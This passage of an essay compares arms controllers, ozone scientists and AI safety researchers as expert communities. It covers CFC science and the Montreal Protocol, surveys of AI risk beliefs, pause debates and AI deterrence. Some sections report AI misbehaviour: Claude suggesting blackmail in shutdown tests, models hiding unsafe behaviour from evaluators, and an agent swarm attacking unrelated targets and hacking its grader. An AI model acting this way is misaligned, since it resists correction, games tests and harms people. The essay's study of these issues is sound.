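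When the Academy doubled its estimate in 1979, British experts doubted that such figures meant much (Jacobs, *New assessments of ozone depletion*, 1980). The European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980) found that the two countries' models gave similar results when they started from similar assumptions. The experts disagreed about whether to believe them. The American models treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, which the Americans thought was good enough because the models reproduced the natural atmosphere fairly well. The British thought a single column left out too much, and showed that one of their own models could give anything from 6 to 22 per cent, depending on how fast it assumed gases moved upwards.

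The two countries also disagreed about how much harm ozone loss would do. The Americans thought a 16 per cent loss of ozone would increase damaging ultraviolet light by 44 per cent at middle latitudes. The British thought a 13 per cent loss would increase the dose of sunburn-causing ultraviolet light by only 12 per cent.

Measurements could not yet show whether CFCs were depleting the ozone layer. The American models implied that CFCs had already destroyed about 2 per cent of the ozone, but American scientists thought they could not detect a loss smaller than 5 per cent. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had risen since the early 1960s, and nobody knew why.

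The United States acted anyway. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health, and by the end of 1978 regulators had banned CFCs from most spray cans. The European Commission concluded that governments could reasonably wait five years, though it admitted five years would not be enough to fix the models.

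The two sides had similar numbers but drew opposite conclusions from them. They met Haas's criterion of shared causal beliefs, since the Commission found that nobody had seriously challenged the theory that chlorine destroys ozone. But they lacked a shared test of validity, because they could not agree whether a simple model counted as evidence. American experts had the same kind of quarrel in 1969 over how many Minuteman missiles would survive an attack.

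When estimates of ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, two members of Congress tried to remove the 1977 law's requirement to regulate, and the Academy's 1982 report helped their case. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, argue that the law's survival was decisive. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, used it to sue the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984, and the settlement brought the agency back into international negotiations. On this account, a law that required officials to act under uncertainty helped bring about action that people usually credit to scientific consensus.

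### The Antarctic hole and the treaty

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey reported that early-spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen about 40 per cent since the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the figure seemed hard to believe. Japanese scientists had reported low ozone the year before without seeing what it meant.

No model had predicted the ozone hole. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect, and then the spring ozone collapsed. The Academy's latest estimate, only a year old, was a loss of 2 to 4 per cent. That was a long-run global average, so it is not directly comparable with the loss over Antarctica. But even if the modellers had all agreed in 1984, their models would still have lacked an important part of the chemistry.

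Farman publicly blamed CFCs. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), who admire the treaty, concede in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that he went beyond his evidence. Other scientists suspected changes in the sun's output or in atmospheric circulation.

Formal negotiations began in December 1986. According to Benedick, most scientists still regarded the hole as an anomaly, and 30 years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss at middle latitudes. In February 1987 Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, thought a cut of 10 to 20 per cent over a decade was the most anyone could expect. On 16 September, 24 countries and the European Community signed a treaty to freeze the use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. The halving was a political compromise, since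 the Americans had asked for much deeper cuts and the Community for little more than a freeze.

While diplomats were finishing the treaty, scientists were flying instruments into the ozone hole on a converted U-2 spy plane and a DC-8. About two weeks after the signing, they announced that they had found high levels of reactive chlorine and the lowest spring ozone yet measured. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had rechecked all the earlier measurements, reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere between 1969 and 1986.

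Benedick says the panel implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", but the sociologist Reiner Grundmann says in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) that it found a consensus that ozone was declining worldwide and no consensus on why. Both can be largely right, because the evidence that chlorine was responsible was much stronger for the Antarctic hole than for the small northern decline. Parson also says in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) that both questions were first resolved in the year after the treaty.

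Governments then tightened the limits quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90.

### How scientists and officials moved governments

Haas interviewed more than 35 people between 1988 and 1990 and read files from the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme. He concluded that the ozone community had affected when governments acted and how strict the rules were. Its members used methods ranging from persuading individuals to taking control of the channels through which governments made decisions.

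The American government sent scientists abroad to explain the case for limits and had its ambassadors press it. American environmentalists gave interviews in Britain and prompted questions in Parliament. They were so effective that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

The community also had to overcome opposition in Washington, where some Reagan administration officials tried late in the negotiations to reverse the American position and have Benedick dismissed. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. After widespread ridicule, President Reagan personally confirmed the policy of strong controls.

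Some of what happened in Europe had little to do with expertise. The European Community's position was prepared by a committee of the past, present and next holders of its presidency. Haas noted that once Britain left this committee, its members could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them later.

### Was there a community at all?

Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, argues that, strictly speaking, the ozone scientists did not form an epistemic community before the joint international assessments of the mid-1980s. Until then, a few scientists campaigned in public and many of their colleagues kept their distance. When Rowland called for a ban on CFC spray cans in the 1970s, many other chemists thought he was an extremist. A trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, suggested that he and Molina were working for the KGB.

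In the early 1980s six organisations published separate reports on ozone science. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist, told Grundmann that industry looked for differences between them, so he set out to replace them with a single report. About 150 scientists from several countries worked on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. Grundmann accepts that governments used such reports to justify controls, but he thinks public alarm did more to bring them about.

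Grundmann's evidence for this is mixed. He counted eight articles on ozone in *The New York Times* in the weeks before the signing and only two in the German press, which fits the difference between American and European policy. But Haas cites a May 1987 report in *Nature* that West Germany was already trying to eliminate CFCs by 2000, so a government could favour strict limits without much newspaper coverage. Grundmann's comparison with climate change is stronger. Climate scientists built a broader consensus through a similar system of assessments, but governments did much less. That shows consensus is not enough, though it may have helped in the ozone case.

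Litfin (1994) raises a different objection in *Ozone discourses*, arguing that "knowledge brokers", people who translate research for policymakers, had influence through how they framed uncertain findings. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of her book, says the idea of an epistemic community is incomplete because it neglects this framing.

The word "hole" is an example of framing. Scientists had previously spoken of depletion, which suggests a slow thinning, and Grundmann credits Rowland with the new metaphor. The hole was not part of the treaty's official justification, but it is hard to believe that negotiators ignored the satellite pictures they had seen. Benedick says he insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, so that opponents could not use an exaggeration against it. Both accounts can be true, since a person can frame a finding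 without misstating it.

### DuPont and the substitutes

A more cynical explanation is that the chemical companies changed sides once they could profit from a ban. In September 1986 an alliance of American producers and users accepted international controls, and DuPont endorsed a cap on emissions the same year. The spray-can ban had also cost American companies sales while their European competitors kept selling, and an international treaty would put everyone under the same rules.

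Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and decided to revive the programme in 1986. This timing suggests that the company's interest followed the prospect of regulation. Prices support this interpretation. In 1987 an expert team working for the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Few customers would pay that much unless the law restricted the cheaper product. Substitutes therefore help explain why DuPont stopped resisting a treaty, but not why a treaty had become likely. The scientists and the people who publicised their work still deserve much of the credit for that.

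Falkner's case is more convincing for the years after 1987, when governments relied on companies to tell them how quickly industry could change. DuPont and others invested in HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do but still damage it. The British producer ICI focused more on HFCs, which contain no chlorine. American and European governments then took different positions on how soon to restrict HCFCs, and each position suited the local industry.

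### Why the ozone scientists could settle their disputes

The ozone scientists were less united than their reputation suggests, but they had advantages the arms controllers lacked, most importantly that they could measure what they were arguing about. In 1980 the Americans said they could detect an ozone loss of 5 per cent, and British and French scientists thought a loss of 2 per cent would be detectable. Scientists who distrusted each other's models could therefore still say what observations would change their minds. Wohlstetter and Rathjens had no comparable way to test their claims except a Soviet attack.

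Scientists could also test the mechanism. Research aircraft found unusual amounts of reactive chlorine where the ozone was disappearing, which changes in air circulation alone would not be expected to produce. The rival theories lost most of their support within about a year. The CFC makers could check such results too. Their trade association paid for the British work in Antarctica after the British government stopped funding it, because the companies wanted the uncertainty resolved either way.

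It also helped that the damage came mainly from one family of industrial chemicals, CFCs. Five companies in four countries dominated production, so a change of policy at DuPont mattered to the whole industry. Substitutes already existed for some uses and could be developed for others, so a country could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were controlled by individual governments that considered them essential to their survival.

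In 2018 Grundmann called ozone a "tame" problem, meaning one with a clear solution and a clear test of success. But in 2002 he had warned that problems look easy only after someone has solved them, and that producers had insisted for years that they had no affordable alternatives. That warning applies to 1980, when nobody could be sure that substitutes would work or that the models were roughly right, and the northern measurements ran against the predicted ozone loss.

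The assessments did not bring the estimates together at first, as the swing from 7 per cent to 16.5 and back down shows. They worked better once scientists from different countries wrote them jointly and had new measurements to include. The treaty made the assessments regular, a format that later assessments of climate and AI borrowed. It also set up separate panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, call the approach "start and strengthen". Andersen helped run the technology panel, so he is not a neutral judge, but the dates support that description. Governments signed a weak treaty in 1987 on disputed evidence, and less than three years later they agreed to end the use of CFCs.

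## What AI safety researchers share and where they split

AI safety researchers can run experiments on existing AI systems, and others can repeat them, much as atmospheric chemists could check each other's measurements. But the systems that worry the researchers most do not exist yet, and they know little more about those systems than the arms controllers knew about nuclear war. Most of the researchers agree that nobody can reliably control such systems. By the autumn of 2026, they were arguing publicly over whether companies should stop trying to build them.

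### Earlier verdicts

In 2019 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew on nuclear history to argue that organised communities of experts could help bring about arms control for military AI. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied Haas's definition of an epistemic community to a broad group of AI researchers, engineers, students and campaigners. He judged that they had strong shared causal beliefs, shared standards of evidence and common policy projects. He acknowledged that others doubted whether experts on military AI were coherent enough to play the part nuclear scientists and strategists played in the ABM Treaty.

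Belfield's best evidence was what the community had achieved. In 2018, for example, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and Google decided not to renew it. This is weak evidence of shared beliefs, because employees can oppose the same contract for different reasons. Belfield attributed much of the community's success to its bargaining power, since companies were competing for a small number of specialists. He left open whether the community would stay cohesive, and expected it to have less chance to influence policy as AI became more political.

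In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied a narrower group through its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and in threats to human survival had merged into one coherent "AI safety epistemic community". They defined this as a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which covers only two of Haas's four criteria. People can read the same forums and enter the same competitions without agreeing on what governments should do.

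### Values

In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, signed, and so did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. AI safety researchers agree at least that preventing such a catastrophe is important enough to change what companies and governments do now. The ozone scientists felt a similar duty towards people who might get skin cancer in the next century, though many AI safety researchers expect the danger within years.

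They disagree about what someone with this value may do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks refusing to build AI would either deprive people of such cures or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from a simpler rule, that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop, and need a very good reason not to.

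In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She compares people who fear that a pause would never end to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. The comparison is unfair to patients who might die during a pause, but she is probably right that people would not forget about a technology this useful.

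AI safety researchers disagree partly about facts, such as how long a pause would last, and partly about whether it is acceptable to help build something dangerous because somebody else would build it less carefully. Kaysen and Raskin had much the same argument in the Kennedy White House over the plan for a smaller first strike.

Other researchers reject the focus on catastrophe altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that Anthropic has concentrated too much on future catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected harm from existing technology, including ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Claude in fraud schemes and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal Mexican government data. A person could worry about both kinds of harm, so Khlaaf's objection is mainly about priorities. Yann LeCun,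 one of the best-known AI scientists, argues instead that the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero.

Neither of them counts as an AI safety researcher under the definition used here, which covers only people who study catastrophic risk. This definition makes the field look more united than AI experts as a whole, just as leaving out Kahn and Teller makes the arms controllers look more united. Governments do consult people whom the definition excludes.

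In their values, AI safety researchers are more like the arms controllers than the ozone scientists. Schelling and Wiesner agreed on what they wanted to prevent but disagreed about whether a world without nuclear weapons was a sensible goal. AI safety researchers also have to decide whether it is right to work for an AI company in order to build AI more responsibly, whereas no ozone scientist had to make that decision about working for DuPont and making CFCs.

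### Causal beliefs

The main belief AI safety researchers share is that alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers intend, is unsolved for systems much more capable than today's. Researchers inside AI companies say this as plainly as the companies' critics do. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with lives. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

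Instrumental convergence is a well-known argument that poorly aligned AI would be dangerous and not just unreliable. A system is less likely to achieve almost any goal if someone switches it off, so a capable system might resist correction even if nobody had trained it to protect itself. Many researchers also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If progress became fast enough, people might not have time to notice a problem and fix it.

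#### What the surveys found

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested whether AI experts accept this reasoning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives average ratings for six of the statements.

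| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
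| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |

The safety researchers and the academics differed by 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated, but by less than 0.4 on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, which is the central prediction of instrumental convergence. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the term. Field found that the least familiar respondents were also the least concerned, and suggested that better explanation would help. It may, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety.

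Only seven safety researchers seem to have answered, since every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths. Most had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field, which could make them more alike than safety researchers in general. At least five must have strongly disagreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, because the average was only 1.29. But the average of 2.57 on the last statement means that at least two did not disagree that future AIs will be tools without their own goals. Even this small, similar group agreed more firmly that there was a danger than on how it would arise.

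*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a much larger survey by AI Impacts, covers AI researchers in general. Its respondents had published at leading AI conferences and answered in 2024. According to Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), over half of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander uses these figures to argue against the suspicion that companies invented the danger to promote their products. They are good evidence against it, since most respondents were academics, but they don't measure how far safety researchers agree with each other.

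Individual estimates suggest that researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk. According to Field, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance of a catastrophe at 99 per cent. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent covers only a decade, so the two are not strictly comparable. Even so, few experiments on a chatbot could provide enough evidence to move someone from 10 per cent to 99. The odds would have to go from 9 to 1 against a catastrophe to 99 to 1 in favour of one, so by the standard rule for updating probabilities, the evidence would need to be about 900 times more likely if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not.

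The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar position in February 2026. It concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, but that the relevant abilities were improving. It also found that experts still disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome was.

#### How hard is alignment?

Most of the policy disagreement depends on how difficult alignment will turn out to be. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that if the problems are hard but Anthropic's methods can solve them, a careful company with good intentions is very valuable. If the problems go well beyond those methods, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone".

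Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he objects to treating the danger as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how people build AI. He has a point, and it is another reason why the risk estimates are hard to compare. One person may assume that companies will carry on as they are, while another assumes they will slow down.

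Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that many years of slowdown would be needed to make the risk very small (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He accepts that choices matter, but doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from aligning superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI helping them.

Ozone scientists were in a similar position around 1980. American and British experts agreed that chlorine destroys ozone but disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose and whether to act at once. Chemists, however, could write out the reactions between chlorine and ozone and measure their speeds in a laboratory, whereas instrumental convergence is a much looser argument, and some of the people most worried about AI may not rely on it. In that respect, AI safety researchers are less united in their causal beliefs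 than either older community.

### Tests of validity

AI safety researchers can experiment on existing models, a source of evidence that the arms controllers never had. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic’s Claude AI model* describes one example, in which Anthropic gave Claude fictional scenarios where it had access to sensitive information and faced shutdown or replacement. In some of the simulated responses, the model suggested blackmail to avoid deactivation.

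Other researchers with access to the model could run the same scenario many times and count how often it attempted blackmail, then repeat the test without the threat that the model would be replaced. Researchers who disagreed about the danger could still agree on the results, as chemists could agree on the amount of chlorine in an air sample.

They would probably disagree about what the results meant. Someone who accepts instrumental convergence could treat the blackmail as an early sign of it. A sceptic could answer that the model had learned from human writing, where a character with a secret and a deadline often turns to blackmail, and was continuing a familiar story. Repeating the test would not settle this, but a scenario without those familiar elements might help.

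#### Proving that something will not happen

Showing that a model is safe is harder than showing that it can misbehave. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem" because researchers have to show that an unacceptable failure will not occur.

If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean tests show only that it probably fails less than once in 1,000 tries. A system with that record could still fail hundreds of times a day if it carried out a million tasks a day.

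The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Navaie points out that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so even a pass could be a sign of deception. Engineers who certify aircraft do not face this problem. It can also lead to circular reasoning, because researchers learn nothing from a test if they count both failures and passes as signs of danger. To avoid that, they would have to say in advance what evidence of honest behaviour would satisfy them.

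#### From today's models to tomorrow's

Claims about future systems are the hardest to test. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Hubinger considers current models low risk but worries about AI that becomes far more capable by repeatedly improving itself. No test of a current model can directly confirm or refute that worry.

In his September essay, Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Investigators can establish what those agents did, but Amodei's prediction that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers is a guess about systems that did not exist when he wrote.

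Amodei's prediction has a date, which makes it easier to check than most claims about nuclear deterrence. By September 2027 people will know whether any swarm has come close. But if nothing happens, he could say that companies improved their safeguards because of his warning. The arms controllers' theory was hard to test for the same reason, since governments that believed it acted in ways that made war less likely.

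Researchers also disagree about when experiments became informative. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight. A critic could reply that superintelligence might differ from current models as much as current models differ from those of 2023. British and American scientists had a similar dispute over their single-column models of the atmosphere, but they eventually had measurements to settle it. AI safety researchers may also get such measurements, but perhaps only after somebody has built the dangerous system.

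Researchers could also make more use of the tests they already have. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and Navaie coded them alone, but the result suggests that citing such checks is uncommon. He calculates that the true share of papers that do so is unlikely to be above 28 per cent. Limited access may be part of the reason, since a company can decide who examines its unreleased models, whereas anyone with an aircraft and the right instruments could sample the stratosphere.

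By this criterion, AI safety researchers resemble the ozone scientists when they study existing models and the arms controllers when they make claims about future ones. Most of their policy disagreements concern future models, so in the disputes that matter most, they are closer to Wohlstetter and Rathjens arguing about missile silos.

### The policy enterprise

AI safety researchers broadly want governments and companies to be able to slow AI development. They disagree about whether to halt it, continue it under conditions, or keep their own country ahead.

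Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company should pause even if it is the only one to do so. The company would stop research that makes models more capable and move its staff to alignment and products, then resume training if nobody followed. Scott Alexander supports a global pause, but objects to campaigns that focus on getting individual companies to stop. Mowshowitz sides with the campaigners, though he thinks the practical difference is smaller than it looks.

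Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants AI development to continue more slowly. In September he proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of development, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. In November he outlined legislation that would include audits and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He also delayed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. According to Parekh (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while the law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days. The gap shows how much harder it is for a company to slow down when its competitors have not agreed to.

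Amodei also wants to stay ahead. In October 2025 he published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, and in 2026 he still argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would keep American export controls while negotiating with China, which puts him in both the second and third camps. Even Lifland overlaps with them a little, because if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

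Many of these people could support the same next step. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Supporters of a halt would need such tools to check that everyone had stopped, and Amodei would need them to check that everyone had slowed down. Similarly, the scientists who prepared for the 1958 conference on surprise attack studied inspection before anyone had agreed what to limit.

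But the request does not commit anyone to using the tools. Field's survey gives some reason to think that the disagreement about using them is more about timing than the final goal. Asked when people should build AGI, most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon" rather than never.

#### The November statement

The quarrel became much more public in November 2026. On the 18th, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accused Anthropic of warning that recursive self-improvement could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also said the company had weakened its safety pledges and used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

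Several prominent AI safety researchers signed, including Irving, Yampolskiy and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI's present harms. Hendrycks said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all recognised the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

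The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a charge that someone opposed to most AI regulation could sign. In its own announcement, the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, which is close to the opposite complaint. Such a coalition could form because the signatories could agree that Anthropic had behaved badly without agreeing on whether it had asked for too much regulation or too little.

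In a general defence of the company, Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic had tried to show that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to make safety something on which companies compete. Amodei made this argument more fully on 30 November. He wrote that when Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice and attracts good staff because of it, other companies grow much more interested in the practice. He acknowledged that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

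That concession is close to the statement's main charge. Amodei thinks that Anthropic's good influence outweighs the acceleration, and the signatories do not. Neither side can easily prove its case, since nobody can observe how the other companies would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed.

The safety researchers who signed probably agree with Hubinger about the danger more than they agree with Verdon, but they joined Verdon against Hubinger's employer. By contrast, Kaysen, who was on the losing side of the argument over Minuteman numbers, wanted half as many missiles as McNamara but remembered the dispute as a genuine intellectual discussion. In 2026 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher (not the political scientist Emanuel Adler), told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Others kept talking, including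 Lifland, who called Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction despite serious disagreements with it.

A fair count of who is on each side has to use a list of people that predates the dispute, such as the contributors to Brennan's 1961 book on arms control. For AI safety, the 2023 statement on extinction risk is a reasonable place to start. Hendrycks and Amodei both signed it, and three years later Hendrycks's organisation was telling investors that Amodei's company was unsafe. The signatories had agreed that the danger was real but not on a policy, which the one-sentence statement did not include.

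AI safety researchers' policy work so far does not closely resemble that of the ozone scientists, who could ask for limits on one family of chemicals, or that of the arms controllers, who could support one treaty for different reasons. The AI researchers' nearest equivalent is the request for tools to slow AI, but that request leaves open whether, when and for how long to use them.

### The three communities compared

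| Haas's criterion | Arms controllers | Ozone scientists | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Prevent nuclear war; split over disarmament | Protect future generations from ozone loss | Prevent an AI catastrophe; split over whether it is right to help build AI |
| Shared causal beliefs | Vulnerable weapons invite a first strike; split over how many are enough | Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone; split at first over how much | Nobody can reliably align superintelligence; split over how the danger would arise and how hard it is to prevent |
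| Shared tests of validity | Abstract models, with no decisive test | Disputed models, then measurements | Repeatable experiments on existing models; no agreed way to judge claims about future ones |
| Common policy enterprise | Negotiated limits, above all on missile defence | Limits on CFCs | Tools to slow AI; split over whether to halt, continue under conditions or stay ahead |

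## Whether AI safety has an idea that does the work of second-strike stability

AI safety researchers have not yet found an idea that does for AI what second-strike stability did for nuclear weapons. Verified limits on computing power come closest, but they depend on inspection methods that nobody has shown to work on a rival state's AI programme.

Second-strike stability addressed a danger that two hostile governments both feared, a war that started because each expected the other to attack. It also gave each government a way to make the other less eager to strike first, by protecting its own weapons. That approach remained sound while experts argued about how many missiles to build. A government could begin without an agreement, because silos protect missiles without the other side's cooperation.

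*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) measures the value of protected weapons by how large a prize would be needed to justify a first strike. Suppose the attacker loses 100 if the strike fails, ignoring the resources spent on mounting it. If the strike has an even chance of success, any prize above 100 justifies it. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must exceed 900. The paper argues that the race to AGI has no such safeguard, because the winner would dominate the loser in everything, and both would suffer if the winner failed to align its AI.

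That may overstate what the winner could do. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could defeat these efforts. If he is right, the loser's nuclear weapons would still protect it from the worst kinds of domination, though not from an AI that nobody controlled.

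### Loss of control as a danger to every state

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the rival might win, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI. Loss of control would harm both countries, whichever won, so it is the nearest counterpart to nuclear war as a danger both governments have reason to fear.

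A shared danger only restrains governments that believe in it. Nobody had to persuade Soviet leaders that a hydrogen bomb could destroy Moscow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them note that AI has had no Hiroshima to unite opinion. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, reports that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

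Even a government that fears losing control of AI may not know how to make its rival less inclined to race. Making its own AI safer does not reduce the rival's fear of losing, and it may not reduce the total danger either. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety sometimes raises the risk, because developers feel able to release less mature systems sooner.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses the rival's fear more directly by considering how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to dominate others. The government could, for example, write respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how an AI should behave, or use hardware that rules out certain capabilities. This resembles Schelling's advice that each side should want the other to feel safe. But a government can rewrite an AI's instructions much faster than it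 can dismantle a missile silo, so a rival would have less reason to rely on those instructions.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known attempt to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm all others, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. That state's rivals could not trust it to hold back, and they would be in danger if it lost control. They would therefore sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none will gain by bidding for dominance.

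A state might escalate its sabotage in steps, first secretly corrupting a rival's training run, then launching open cyberattacks, then destroying data centres, and finally threatening targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think current projects are vulnerable to all of this. Data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest treating AI research done entirely without people as a red line that would provoke sabotage.

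#### What the critics say

Each state would have to know what the other was doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss a real advance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack. Schelling had worried about the same two errors in warning systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the red line in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

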